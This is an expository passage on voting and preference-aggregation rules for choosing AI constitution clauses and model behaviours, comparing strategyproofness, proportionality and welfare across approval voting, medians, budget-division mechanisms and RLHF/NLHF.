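People who write a constitution often have to choose several clauses from a longer list, as in Collective Constitutional AI. Suppose nine stakeholders choose three clauses. Five approve a, b and c, and the other four approve only d. Approval voting, which takes the clauses with the most approvals, adopts a, b and c, so the other four get no clause they approve. But approval voting is strategyproof if people want as many of their approved clauses adopted as possible.

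Proportional approval voting instead gives each voter 1 point for the first adopted clause they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and adopts the set of clauses with the highest total. It adopts d and two of the others, which score 11.5 points against 9.2 for a, b and c. However, it gives voters a reason to hide their support for popular clauses. If three voters approve a, b and c and two approve a, b and d, it adopts a, b and c. If one of the last two claims to approve only d, it adopts a, b and d, the three clauses that voter actually approves.

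Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proves that no rule avoids both problems. The theorem concerns rules that turn approval ballots from n voters into exactly k winners without using chance. No such rule can have all of these properties:

- If at least n/k voters approve only one option, and nobody else approves it, that option wins.
- A voter never gains by leaving approved options off the ballot. Gaining here means keeping every approved winner and adding at least one more.
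- Options that nobody approves do not win.

Peters used a computer to prove a small case, then extended it to larger ones by hand. He added the third property in 2020 after readers found a gap in the original proof. The first two properties are weak versions of proportionality and strategyproofness, so stronger versions fail as well.

Florian Brandl and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2021 for votes that divide something between options, such as flats between rules for allocating them. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) state it in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*. Each voter approves some options, and their benefit is the total share those options get. No voting rule can be strategyproof, be efficient (leaving no way to help one voter without hurting another) and always give every voter a benefit above zero.

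Giving everything to the option with the most approvals is strategyproof and efficient. But if five people approve only A and four approve only B, the four get nothing. The conditional utilitarian rule, from *Fair mixing* (2017), would instead split the total into nine equal shares, one per voter, and give each share to the most popular option that voter approves. This rule is strategyproof and gives every voter something, but it is not always efficient.

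Aziz and colleagues require efficiency and fairness, and study how much a voter can gain by lying. Under the Nash product rule, which maximises the product of everyone's benefits, lying can at most double a voter's benefit. No rule can guarantee a lower limit if it also gives every group that agrees on some option an average benefit in proportion to its size. Under several other fair rules, the factor by which lying can multiply a voter's benefit grows with the number of voters or options. In simulations of the Nash product rule, at least one voter could gain by lying in almost every vote, but the gains were small.

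The result also covers benefits that are weighted sums of the shares, and a lottery is mathematically a division of probability. The result therefore applies to Blair and Larson's lottery, provided the set of statements is fixed and an honest description gives the model the stakeholder's true benefits. In the housing example, the lie increased the benefit by 9%, well below the limit of 100%.

### A strategyproof and proportional median

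For two behaviours, honesty and proportionality are compatible. Suppose three voters decide what share of flats the system allocates by need, with the rest going to long-term residents. Their ideals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Now add four fixed points, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and take the median of all seven numbers:

0, 0.2, 1/3, **0.4**, 2/3, 0.9, 1

The result is the median, 0.4. If the third voter reports 1 instead of 0.9, the median doesn't change, while an average would rise from 0.5 to 0.533.

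With n voters, the rule uses n + 1 fixed points. Because these points don't depend on the votes, the rule is strategyproof and group strategyproof for the same reasons as the ordinary median, as long as preferences are single-peaked.

The fixed points make the rule proportional. If five of nine stakeholders want 0% and four want 100%, the ordinary median is 0%, and the minority has no influence on the result. With ten fixed points at 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on, the median of the nineteen numbers is 4/9. Random dictatorship gives the minority the same influence on average, but it requires a lottery.

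Proportionality can reduce total benefit. If each person's benefit falls in proportion to the result's distance from their ideal, the nine stakeholders lose 4.44 in total at 4/9, compared with 4 at the ordinary median. The proportional rule's result can also differ from the average. If two people want 50% and 100%, the rule gives 50%, while their average is 75%. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) shows that this gap of 25 percentage points is the largest possible under the rule, and that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller one.

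### What more options cost

With three or more behaviours, separate medians may not add up to 100%, as when three groups each wanted an entire block of flats and nobody got any. Freeman and colleagues found a solution, the independent markets mechanism, in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019). For three voters, it works like this:

1. Place four extra points at 0, t, 2t and 3t, with t starting at zero. No point may go above 1.
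2. For each behaviour, take the median of the three reported shares and the four points.
3. Raise t until the medians add up to 1.

The three groups with conflicting demands now each get a third of the block, at t = 1/3. With only two behaviours, the method gives the same result as the proportional median. It remains strategyproof for individuals if people judge a division by the sum of its differences from their ideal across all behaviours.

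Protection against collusion is lost. If the first two groups both report (1/2, 1/2, 0), the result becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Each colluder's total difference from its ideal falls from 1.33 to 1.2, while the third group's rises to 1.6. But the colluders have to trust each other, because if only the first group keeps the deal, the result is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and that group's difference rises to 1.5.

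The mechanism also loses efficiency. Suppose two stakeholders both want the system to allocate 80% of flats under A, but one wants the remaining 20% under B and the other under C. The mechanism returns 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, although both would prefer 80% A, 10% B and 10% C.

The result can also be further from the average proposal. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* measures this distance by adding up the gaps between the result and the average over all options, for a maximum of 2. With two options, the best possible guarantee is a distance of at most 0.5. With three, the paper's method guarantees at most about 0.67, while independent markets cannot guarantee less than 0.686. As the number of options grows, the worst case for both methods approaches 2, so the result can have almost nothing in common with the average.

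### The rules compared

The table lists quantile fairness as not proportional because it depends only on the least satisfied person, so A's four supporters count for no more than one would. RLHF and NLHF are not proportional either, because a five-to-four majority between two answers decides every case if nothing limits how far the model may move.

| Rule | Can one person gain by lying? | Can a group gain by lying together? | Proportional? | Welfare | Main assumptions |
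| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF that adopts the top score | Yes | Yes | No | Can lose more than NLHF, and a linear model can violate unanimity | One reward model fits everyone |
| NLHF | Yes | Yes | No | Smallest possible worst-case loss from single comparisons | Each person's choices fit a Bradley-Terry model |
| Highest quantile score | Yes | Yes | No, but everyone ranks the result above at least 37% of policies | Efficient if the method picks the highest total among equally fair policies | Known environment, and a neutral description of the actions |
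| Nash product lottery | Yes, but a lie can at most double their benefit | Yes | Yes, in the core | Efficient | Benefits are never negative |
| Random dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes, on average | Can miss a compromise that everyone prefers | People accept a decision by lot |
| Ordinary median | No | No | No | Smallest total distance from people's ideals | One number, single-peaked preferences |
| Proportional median | No | No | Yes | Within 25 percentage points of the average | Two behaviours, single-peaked preferences |
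| Independent markets | No | Yes | Yes | Can choose a division that everyone likes less than another | People add up the differences from their ideal |
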